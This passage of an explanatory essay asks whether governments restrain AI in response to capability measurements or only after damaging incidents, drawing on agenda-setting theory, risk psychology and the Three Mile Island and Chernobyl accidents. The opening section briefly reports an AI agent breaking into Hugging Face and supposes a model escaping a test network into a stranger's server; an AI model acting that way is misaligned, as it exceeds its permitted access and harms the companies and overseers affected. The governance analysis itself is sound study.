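# Whether governments restrain AI in response to capability measurements or only after damaging incidents

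## The question and the terms needed to follow it

AI systems now help build their successors by writing code and running experiments at the leading laboratories, and some laboratories publish figures on how much of this work AI does. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how laws, agencies and agreements steer the technology, ask whether such figures can lead a government to slow or limit AI development, or whether governments act only after an AI system has done visible damage. Political scientists and psychologists have studied the same problem for decades in cases involving reactors, oil tankers and epidemics.

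In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that AI led about a quarter of its research and development. The same year, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The question is whether governments act on measurements like the first or only after incidents like the second. The break-in harmed a specific company at a specific time, whereas the estimate reported no immediate harm. Yet the estimate may matter more, because if AI systems take over the research that improves AI systems, every other danger could arrive sooner and officials would have less time to prepare.

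### Triggers and degrees of restraint

Three kinds of trigger might prompt a government to act. A *capability metric* is a numerical measure of what AI systems can do, such as a test score, the length of task they complete or the share of research work they carry out. A *capability demonstration* publicly shows that a system can do something dangerous, before it has caused harm. An *incident* is an event in which a system causes damage, or breaks into, disrupts or endangers something real. A model's escape from a sealed test network is a demonstration if its developer publishes the logs, but it becomes an incident if the model gets into a stranger's server, even if the stranger loses no money.

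A *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that shows people a larger danger ahead. A *precursor* is an earlier, smaller failure of the same kind as a later accident. Many precursors never become warning shots because nobody notices them.

*Restraint* here means government action that limits development or use, and it comes in four degrees:

- In an *inquiry*, the government collects information. It holds hearings, appoints a commission or subpoenas documents, and companies may carry on as before.
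- Under a *voluntary commitment*, companies promise the government to do something or refrain from it, and the law does not punish them if they break their word.
- A *binding duty* is a standing legal obligation, for instance to hold a licence, pass a test or file regular reports.
- A *halt* stops development or use, for a time or for good.

This ladder ranks measures by legal force, which is only a rough guide to their effect. Companies sometimes keep an expensive promise and ignore a statute that nobody enforces. An inquiry limits nothing, but it is included as the lowest degree because the higher degrees so often begin with one.

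The *response lag* is the time from a warning to a given degree of restraint. One warning can have several lags, such as days to the first hearing and years to the first law. Lawmakers can try to shorten the lag with a *trigger threshold*, a value set in advance at which a duty or power takes effect. For example, a town might have to close its flood gates when the river reaches a certain height.

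### Research automation and the intelligence explosion

*Research automation* means AI systems doing AI research and development with little human help. The worry is that it would lead to an *intelligence explosion*, very fast AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The mathematician I.J. Good introduced the scenario in the 1960s. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also gives a later version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people or machines invest cognitive work in improving cognition, and this speeds up the returns on that kind of work.

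Suppose AI systems do all of a laboratory's research on a fixed stock of chips and take a year to make the software twice as efficient. The laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but further improvements are harder to find. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven, so progress accelerates. If each takes three times as much work, the next takes eighteen months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. In this simple model, an explosion requires each doubling to take less than twice the work of the one before.

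Real research has other limits too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks: computing power, data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs and experiments that take a long time. Any of these could prevent twice as many researchers from finishing in half the time. The paper asks for better estimates of the returns to research effort, which suggests that nobody knows which side of the line AI research falls on. Researchers disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion. According to *AI Researchers' Views*, many reject the idea outright, and the field has a reputation for failing to deliver on huge promises. Meanwhile, ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, included a workshop on self-improving AI in its 2026 programme.

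A government would need measurements to detect the onset of rapid capability gains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics to track how far automation has gone and how it affects AI progress and human oversight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that laboratories track the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code that AI writes, error rates, and the kinds of research problems that people hand over to AI. It also found in April 2026 that there were no real-time indicators of rapid capability gains.

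Companies hold most of these data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* therefore recommends that policymakers consider requiring companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of progress. A reporting requirement is already a binding duty on the ladder above, so a government that hopes to measure first and restrain later may have to impose one duty to get the measurements meant to justify others.

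### How a problem gets onto a government's agenda

Governments know of far more problems than they act on. The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy to find out why some issues advance and others stall, and published his answer in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists may have worked out long before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream consists of the partisan make-up of government, interest groups' preferences and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

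A *policy window* is a short period in which a large change can pass. It opens when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to join the three, and Kingdon calls such people *policy entrepreneurs*. They do best if they have a proposal ready before the window opens.

In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as one for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Research automation is such a situation, because a finance ministry can see a figure as a productivity gain while an agency that tests AI systems sees the same figure as a hazard.

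Kingdon's theory includes what he called indicators, which are numbers such as unemployment and crime rates. Changes in them can open a policy window by themselves. Capability metrics are indicators in this sense. But Kingdon thought that indicators often fail to make a problem self-evident and need "a little push" (quoted in Birkland, 2019, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*). The push may come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

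Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, has spent much of his career on that push. Kingdon's account was too loose to test, so Birkland tightened it in a 1997 book. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the book's definition of a potential *focusing event*. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. It becomes an actual focusing event when it puts its problem on the political agenda.

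Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm, so a sufficiently dramatic demonstration of an AI capability might qualify as a potential focusing event even if nobody has been hurt. A capability metric will usually fail the test of simultaneous discovery, because specialists see the trend early and argue about it for months, while the public hears of it late or never.

Even so, DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between events and indicators. In the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, case counts climbed so fast that the outbreaks reached the agenda much as a sudden disaster does. COVID-19 profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the American media, even though it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. A capability metric that doubled every few months might conceivably put AI on the agenda in the same way. An obvious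 weakness of this comparison is that a capability metric, unlike the epidemic figures, does not count people who are ill or dead.

Damaging events don't always lead to new policy either. After the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States, by contrast, repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival camps fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Birkland has since called his early theory "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. In his later view, a focusing event can break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend, but it does not create new policies by itself.

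Early AI policy gives the event-driven view some support. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) attribute several shifts to high-profile incidents of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance. These include the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in British visa selection, an act on the use of AI in job interviews, and a California law requiring bots to identify themselves. They offer these as examples and do not test whether the incidents caused the shifts. The two laws also regulate narrow uses of AI and do not limit the development of more capable systems.

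### Vivid events and rare risks

There are psychological reasons why a damaging incident might influence governments more than a capability measurement. Paul Slovic, who has studied risk perception since the 1970s, argued that people treat an accident as a signal. A train crash may kill many passengers but disturb few people beyond their families, because people believe they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology, such as a nuclear reactor, can harm a whole industry if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The death toll is therefore a poor guide to an accident's political effect. By this reasoning, a minor AI incident could have large consequences, provided people blame AI in general rather than one careless company.

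Memory adds to the effect because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In experiments in the 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how common 41 causes of death were. Participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. The only AI catastrophes people can remember are from films.

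Experience often makes people less afraid of rare dangers than statistics do. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, reported an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read descriptions of gambles with the odds stated. The other half saw two buttons, each with hidden odds. Each click showed one outcome drawn from that button's odds, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real money. Each student faced three of six problems. Points were worth two cents each, and one option always had a slightly better average payoff.

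| Better option on average | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose better option, odds described | Chose better option, odds sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 (80%) | Win 3 for sure | Win nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| Win 4 (20%) | Win 3 (25%) | Win 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 32 (10%) | Lose 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 4 (80%) | Lose nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
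| Win 32 (10%) | Win 3 for sure | Win 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 (2.5%) | Win 3 (25%) | Win 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem the difference was in the direction expected if people who learn by sampling give rare outcomes too little weight, though in the second problem it was too small to be statistically significant. The third row is the closest to a decision about safety, since the student chooses between a small certain loss and a 10% risk of a big one. Of the students who were shown the odds, 64% took the small loss, compared with 28% of those who had to learn them by clicking.

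What the students had seen explains most of their choices. The median student clicked only about 15 times per problem, and in so few draws a rare outcome tends to appear less often than its odds imply, or never. In the safety-like problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its odds implied chose to run the risk, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as its odds implied. Recent draws, which seldom include a rare event, also counted for more. The later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the earlier half predicted 59%.

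Psychologists have argued over whether sampling error fully explains the effect. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar attribute it to such error, meaning that people draw too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains. The dispute hardly matters for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the sample contains no case of it.

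Years in which AI systems do no great harm can therefore teach officials that the systems are harmless, and an incident can reverse that lesson, but only while the incident is recent. Experiments in which students play for a few cents are weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave, and a cabinet also has advisers who can tell it the odds.

A description of a danger might be enough to move a government if it included the size of the possible loss and its probability. The students who read descriptions like that gave rare events *more* weight than they deserved. A capability metric includes neither figure. If AI does 25% of a laboratory's research, that is not a 25% chance of harm, and somebody has to explain how that share could lead to danger before a minister can weigh the risk.

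### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis worth testing is that governments impose binding duties and halts on AI only after damaging incidents, though metrics and demonstrations can lead to inquiries and voluntary commitments. One clear case of a binding duty that rested on measurements alone would count heavily against this hypothesis. A stricter version, that only incidents produce any restraint at all, is easy to refute, since a single hearing about a worrying test score would be a counterexample.

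The rival hypothesis is that measurements can lead governments to restrain AI, including through binding duties, under certain conditions. Kingdon's theory and the psychology of risk suggest four possibilities. First, the government can obtain the measurements from a source independent of the companies it would restrain. Second, experts broadly agree on the harm the measurements indicate. Third, a workable remedy exists and is politically feasible. Fourth, a public body has the legal power to act, ideally with a trigger threshold set before anyone knows whom it will affect. Without these conditions, both hypotheses predict much the same thing, talk and promises until a damaging incident occurs.

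Stix and Maas recount one episode that seems to favour the second view. In the 1950s and 1960s, a community of technical and social scientists opposed anti-missile defences. By persuading key officials in Washington and keeping up links with Soviet colleagues, they helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. No missile-defence disaster had prompted the treaty. However, the scientists relied more on a theory of deterrence than on a measurement, and everyone they spoke to remembered Hiroshima.

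Many cases will be mixed in this way, with years of measurements before the event and a law after it. In these cases, it matters which proposals already existed when the event happened, what degree of restraint the government had already reached, and how long it took to move from that degree to the next.

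## Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began to lose its cooling water, and part of its core melted. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, ranks the accident as the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear power regulation. Writers on AI sometimes cite it as a classic example of a warning shot. Before the accident, engineers had calculated, observed and documented much of what went wrong, so the government's response to those warnings can be compared with its response to the accident.

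### How the reactor lost its water

A reactor of this type heats water to around 300°C under enough pressure to keep it liquid. Pumps circulate this water between the core and steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to turn a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens.

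That morning the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed, so no water got through for eight minutes. The water around the core could no longer shed its heat, so the pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically, all within about eight seconds. The fuel still needed cooling because radioactive decay kept producing heat, as it does after any shutdown.

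The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went off, the operators thought the valve had closed.

Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace it, but the operators reduced their flow because they believed there was too much water. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, which was rising. Their training had taught them never to let that tank fill completely. The reactor was in fact short of water, and the pressuriser level was rising because water in the reactor had begun to boil and the steam pushed the remaining water up towards the open valve.

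The staff later switched off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking badly because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The water around the top of the core then boiled away, and that part of the core overheated. At 6.22 they closed a second valve in line with the stuck one and stopped the leak, but they did not restore steady cooling until the evening. Engineers did not learn that about half the core had melted until the 1980s, when clean-up crews put cameras into the reactor, so officials in 1979 were responding to what they believed was a milder accident.

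### The release and the evacuation

The concrete building around the reactor held nearly all the dangerous material. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission estimated that 2.4 to 13 million curies of radioactive gases escaped, mostly xenon, which the body hardly absorbs. Radioactive iodine is far more dangerous because it collects in the thyroid, but only 13 to 17 curies of it escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem each, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

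The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the release had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, counts more than a dozen epidemiological studies. In one of the largest, University of Pittsburgh researchers followed about 32,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and found no consistent rise in cancer deaths over two decades. In 1997, however, the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues reported more lung cancer and leukaemia in the areas where the gases had probably drifted, and argued that the official dose estimates were too low. Doses as small as those estimates could not plausibly explain such an increase, so the disagreement depends on how much radiation escaped. The Kemeny Commission judged mental stress to be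 the main health effect.

There were good reasons for the stress. On 30 March a helicopter crew measured a high level of radiation directly above the plant. The release was brief, but NRC officials in Maryland misread the measurement and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Many more people left than he had advised to. ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on an engineering history site, puts the number at over 100,000 and notes that most could return by 4 April.

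Twelve days before the accident, Columbia Pictures released *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. Walker recounts a scene in which a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. The accident fits Slovic's account of accidents as signals well, because Americans already had a story about what a reactor accident might mean and were already bitterly debating nuclear power.

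### What engineers already knew

A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT prepared the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the NRC published in 1975. The team identified chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated how often each part or operator would fail, and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The team found that small leaks, and ordinary disturbances followed by further failures, contributed more to the risk because they were much more common.

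The Kemeny Commission later concluded from the study's figures that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island was to be expected over the more than 400 reactor-years that American reactors had run.

Few people had read the study that way. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that of meteorites. Supporters of nuclear power used it as reassurance. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study greatly understated its own uncertainty, but urged the NRC to pay more attention to small leaks and human error, as the study's results implied it should. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident, but had done little about small leaks and human error.

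Engineers also had a precursor to learn from. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also built by Babcock & Wilcox, suffered nearly the same failure. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, dated 7 October 1977, describes the sequence. A false signal cut off the water to one steam generator. The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Within six minutes the reactor's water was at boiling point, and the level in the pressuriser rose to its maximum. About 25 minutes later an operator realised that the relief valve was open and shut the one behind it.

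Three Mile Island was running at 97% of full power, but Davis-Besse had been at only 9%, so its operators had much less heat to deal with and more time to find the mistake. They did no serious damage to the core, and few people outside the industry heard about the incident.

Several engineers saw what might have happened. The Kemeny Commission traced their warnings:

- Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in November 1977 that operators needed clearer instructions about when to turn off the emergency pumps.
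- Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter in February 1978. At full power, Dunn wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have come out of the water.
- Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had worked out independently that the pressuriser level could mislead operators during a small leak. Babcock & Wilcox received the analysis in 1978.
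- NRC staff made a similar point in an internal memo in January 1978, but the agency did not pass the warning to the utilities.

Dunn's proposed instructions stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox. Another department worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system and damage it, and asked for an answer in August 1978. The question was still unresolved when the accident happened. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pressed for action on Davis-Besse for months, got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

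In fairness to officials, the warnings were unclear. The calculation's numbers were disputed, the precursor had ended safely, and the memos were among many about faults that never hurt anyone. But the remedy was simple. According to the Kemeny Commission, the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, and a page of instructions might have been enough to ensure that they did.

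### The government's response

The first restraints came within weeks:

| Date | Measure | Degree of restraint | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1979 | Carter appoints the Kemeny Commission | Inquiry | 2 weeks |
| May 1979 | NRC orders keep other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut until their owners make changes | Temporary halt | 6 weeks |
| July 1979 | NRC orders the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to stay shut; it restarts in October 1985 | Halt at one reactor | 3 months |
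| March 1979 to February 1980 | NRC issues no operating licences | Temporary halt to new operation | Immediate |
| August 1980 | NRC adopts new rules on emergency planning | Binding duty | 17 months |
| November 1980 | NRC sets out its detailed post-accident requirements in a document called NUREG-0737 | Binding duty, through orders and licence conditions | 20 months |

The pause in licensing applied only to reactors that did not yet have licences. The NRC ended it in stages, allowing the first new reactor to run at low power in February 1980 and issuing the first full-power licence in August.

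The halts came well before most of the new binding duties, so the government did not escalate one step at a time. The NRC already had the legal power to keep a reactor shut or withhold a licence, and could use it within hours. New rules took longer because the agency had to decide what to require of every plant. This supports one of the rival hypothesis's conditions, that a public body should hold the power to act beforehand, although at Three Mile Island the NRC used that power only after the damage.

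The new requirements addressed problems the accident had exposed. Plants had to install an instrument that showed the relief valve's actual position and better ways to detect when the core was short of water. They also had to put an adviser with engineering training on each shift and prepare emergency plans, including possible evacuation, for the area within about ten miles.

The Kemeny Commission reported on 30 October 1979. It found that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Its harshest criticism was of the attitudes of the industry and the regulator. It argued that years of safe operation had persuaded both that reactors were safe enough. Its recommendations included replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter rejected that change but replaced the chairman and strengthened the post.

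Neither the commission nor Congress imposed a general halt on construction. The commission debated a moratorium on new construction permits, but no version won a majority. The House of Representatives voted down a six-month ban in November 1979.

The industry restrained itself too. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong reason to police one another, since an accident at a badly run plant could close well-run ones too. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and reports their grades privately to chief executives. Insurers take the results into account, which gives companies a financial reason to follow the inspectors' advice. INPO was voluntary in that no statute created it, but a company that ignored it risked its standing with its peers, its insurer and the NRC. It later became the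 model for an international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

Some of the tightening began before the accident. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* lists placing at least two resident inspectors at plants among the major changes since 1979. But the agency had started placing resident inspectors in 1978, and the accident helped it extend a programme it already wanted.

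### Did the accident end reactor building?

A common account runs from the accident to stricter rules, from stricter rules to higher costs, and from higher costs to cancelled plants. ETHW gives a version of it. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a compilation by the US government's energy statistics agency, makes it possible to check the dates:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences |
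|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| **1979** | **0** | **6** | **0** |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Most of the decline in American reactor orders came before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have caused it. Orders collapsed between 1974 and 1975, four years before the accident. From 1975 to 1978, utilities ordered only 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Of the 124 cancellations on record up to 2003, 53 came before 1979.

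Reactor construction continued after 1979. The United States had 69 operable reactors at the end of that year and 112 at the end of 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had started.

The earlier boom had depended on unusually favourable terms. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, and expected to lose money on it. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers. Walker puts the two companies' losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but the offers helped convince utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Yearly orders rose from none in 1964 to 29 in 1967. The buyer of Oyster Creek belonged to General Public Utilities, which later owned Three Mile Island.

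Demand for electricity then fell short of forecasts. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years, and a utility that expected this to continue had to order large plants long in advance. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate. At 3% a year, demand takes 23 years to double, so companies were paying for power stations they would not need until much later. High interest rates made the mistake more expensive, because a utility must borrow for years before a reactor earns anything.

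Construction costs were also climbing. In a 2016 study, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that inflation-adjusted costs per unit of capacity nearly tripled across American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Stricter rules account for part of this increase. A 1971 court ruling forced regulators to examine each plant's environmental effects in more depth, and in 1973 they tightened emergency cooling requirements. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to further work on fire protection. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*, a survey of abandoned projects, lists weak demand forecasts, financing problems, state approvals and competition from coal among the industry's troubles in the early 1970s. Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* puts the rising cost of new plants first among the causes of the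 decline.

Still, the accident probably sped up cancellations. The Energy Information Administration's figures imply that at the end of 1978, 125 reactors had been ordered but did not yet have a full-power licence. By 2003, utilities had cancelled 71 of them and brought 51 into operation, and three remained unfinished. The yearly rate is more informative than the number of cancellations, because the stock of unfinished reactors was shrinking. Utilities cancelled about 6% of that stock each year from 1974 to 1978, and about 12% each year from 1980 to 1984.

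The accident could explain the doubled rate of cancellation if it frightened investors and delayed plants under construction, but so could the very high interest rates and deep recession of the early 1980s. Cancellations peaked in 1982, three years after the accident, when the Tennessee Valley Authority alone dropped four partly built reactors because demand had not grown as the agency had forecast. National totals do not show how much each of these causes contributed.

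The accident's effect can sometimes be traced at individual plants. Shoreham, a reactor on Long Island, was well under construction in 1979. The emergency planning rules of 1980 required its owner to have a credible plan for evacuating a crowded island, and in 1983 Suffolk County decided that no such plan was possible and refused to take part. The plant received a full-power licence in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted. Its costs had been rising for years, but without the accident the county would not have had this means of stopping it.

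The accident also reduced output in the short term. Nuclear plants generated 9% less electricity in 1980 than in 1978, partly because reactors stood idle while their owners made changes. The fleet later improved, producing 88% of its maximum possible output in 2003, up from 64.5% in 1978. Supporters of INPO give it some of the credit, though many other things changed over those 25 years.

### Calculations, precursors and the accident

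On reactor operation, the case favours the hypothesis that binding duties follow damage. Before the accident, the NRC had a calculation that pointed to small leaks, an earlier incident with the same kind of stuck valve and a memo from its own staff, but none of these led it even to warn operators. The accident led to orders within weeks and a long list of duties within two years. It did almost no measurable harm to health, but it destroyed an expensive reactor and drove many thousands of people from their homes, so it was a damaging incident by any reasonable standard.

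California is a counterexample on reactor building. In 1976, three years before the accident, the state banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Nobody could deny that the country lacked a permanent disposal site, and a ballot campaign for even harsher limits made a moderate law attractive to people who might otherwise have opposed it. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 on the ground that a state may decide whether nuclear power makes economic sense. Much of the restraint that people credit to Three Mile Island also had causes other than the accident, and some of it came from utilities that had re-estimated demand and found they did not need the power.

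## Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. Governments adopted two treaties within five months, and writers on AI governance often cite the accident as proof that a disaster can produce international law quickly. But neither treaty dealt with the reactor's worst faults, which Soviet engineers had known about for years.

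### A reactor that sped up when its water boiled

The reactor was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. A chain reaction continues when neutrons from one splitting uranium atom split others, and slow neutrons do this best. In most power reactors the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons and the water mainly absorbs them. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and the extra heat boiled more water. Physicists call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles.

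The effect was absent with fresh fuel and grew as the fuel aged. According to later calculations, losing all the water could add about five times the reactivity needed to make a chain reaction grow too fast for any mechanical control. The designers had calculated that losing the water would shut the reactor down.

The control rods had a second fault. Each had a section that absorbed neutrons and, hanging below it, a section of graphite. When operators fully withdrew a rod, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. If most of them started at the top, an emergency stop could raise the reactor's power before lowering it.

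### Leningrad and Ignalina

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the fullest account of who knew this. The IAEA is a body in the UN system that promotes civil nuclear power and sets voluntary safety standards. The account includes a report by a Soviet commission, led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg, that had gone through the design files.

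On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. In 1976, however, a commission of the ministry in charge of the design called for more work on whether the shutdown system could cope with a sudden increase in steam. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. Ten years later, no RBMK had one, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

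According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, one rule added after Leningrad required operators to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. This shutdown threshold worked badly. Operators thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread, and no alarm sounded when the reactor crossed it. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

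In late 1983, engineers measured the control-rod effect while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded in 1986. The Kurchatov Institute warned that inserting the rods for an emergency stop might strengthen the reaction. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211 rods. Nobody imposed the limit, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that the problem had "apparently" been forgotten.

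Nothing followed, partly because many engineers believed that the dangerous combination of conditions would never arise. Improving the void coefficient would also have meant getting less energy from each load of fuel or paying for richer fuel. The regulator was also weak. Soviet rules already required designers to prove a reactor safe in all conditions if a rise in its power could cause a further rise. The designers neither did this nor declared the violation, and until 1984 the nuclear safety inspectorate belonged to the ministry responsible for the design.

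These measurements failed where even the more optimistic hypothesis predicts failure, since the inspectors were not independent and the experts did not agree on the danger. A remedy was available, however, as engineers had proposed fixes for the same faults before the accident. Less than six and a half weeks after the explosion, the Soviet authorities announced extra neutron absorbers, a minimum of 30 rods instead of 15, and new stops to keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

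### From the explosion to the Vienna meeting

On the night of the accident, staff set out to test whether a turbine cut off from its steam could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down, until diesel generators took over. The reactor's power fell almost to zero, and the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it again. They then ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. The pumps slowed, the water boiled, and somebody pressed the emergency stop, which lowered the rods back into the reactor. Explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. The IAEA advisers could not say for certain what began the surge, but judged that the descending rods were probably decisive.

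About 30 people died within three months of the accident. The authorities moved about 116,000 people out of the area that year and more than 200,000 others later. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths vary widely. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of alarming events compiled by an AI research group, cites a World Health Organization figure of about 9,000, which others dispute.

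The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about the accident. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radiation on a worker's shoes. The staff first suspected their own reactor, but the mixture of radioactive elements and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences admitting an accident.

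The IAEA's governing board decided on 21 May to have two treaties drafted. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states began work on 21 July and agreed both texts by consensus on 15 August. Soviet scientists explained the accident only after that, at a meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. They brought a great deal of data and won praise for their openness, but they blamed the operators and left out the rod effect. Western analysts worked out the effect for themselves, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

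Governments could agree the treaties before anyone had explained the accident because neither treaty depended on its cause.

### What the two treaties require

The IAEA's members adopted both treaties on 26 September 1986. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another state. The state where the accident happens must then:

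- notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the agency, of what happened, when and where;
- promptly supply the information it has on the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective steps, and keep this up to date;
- answer affected states' further questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

All parties must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

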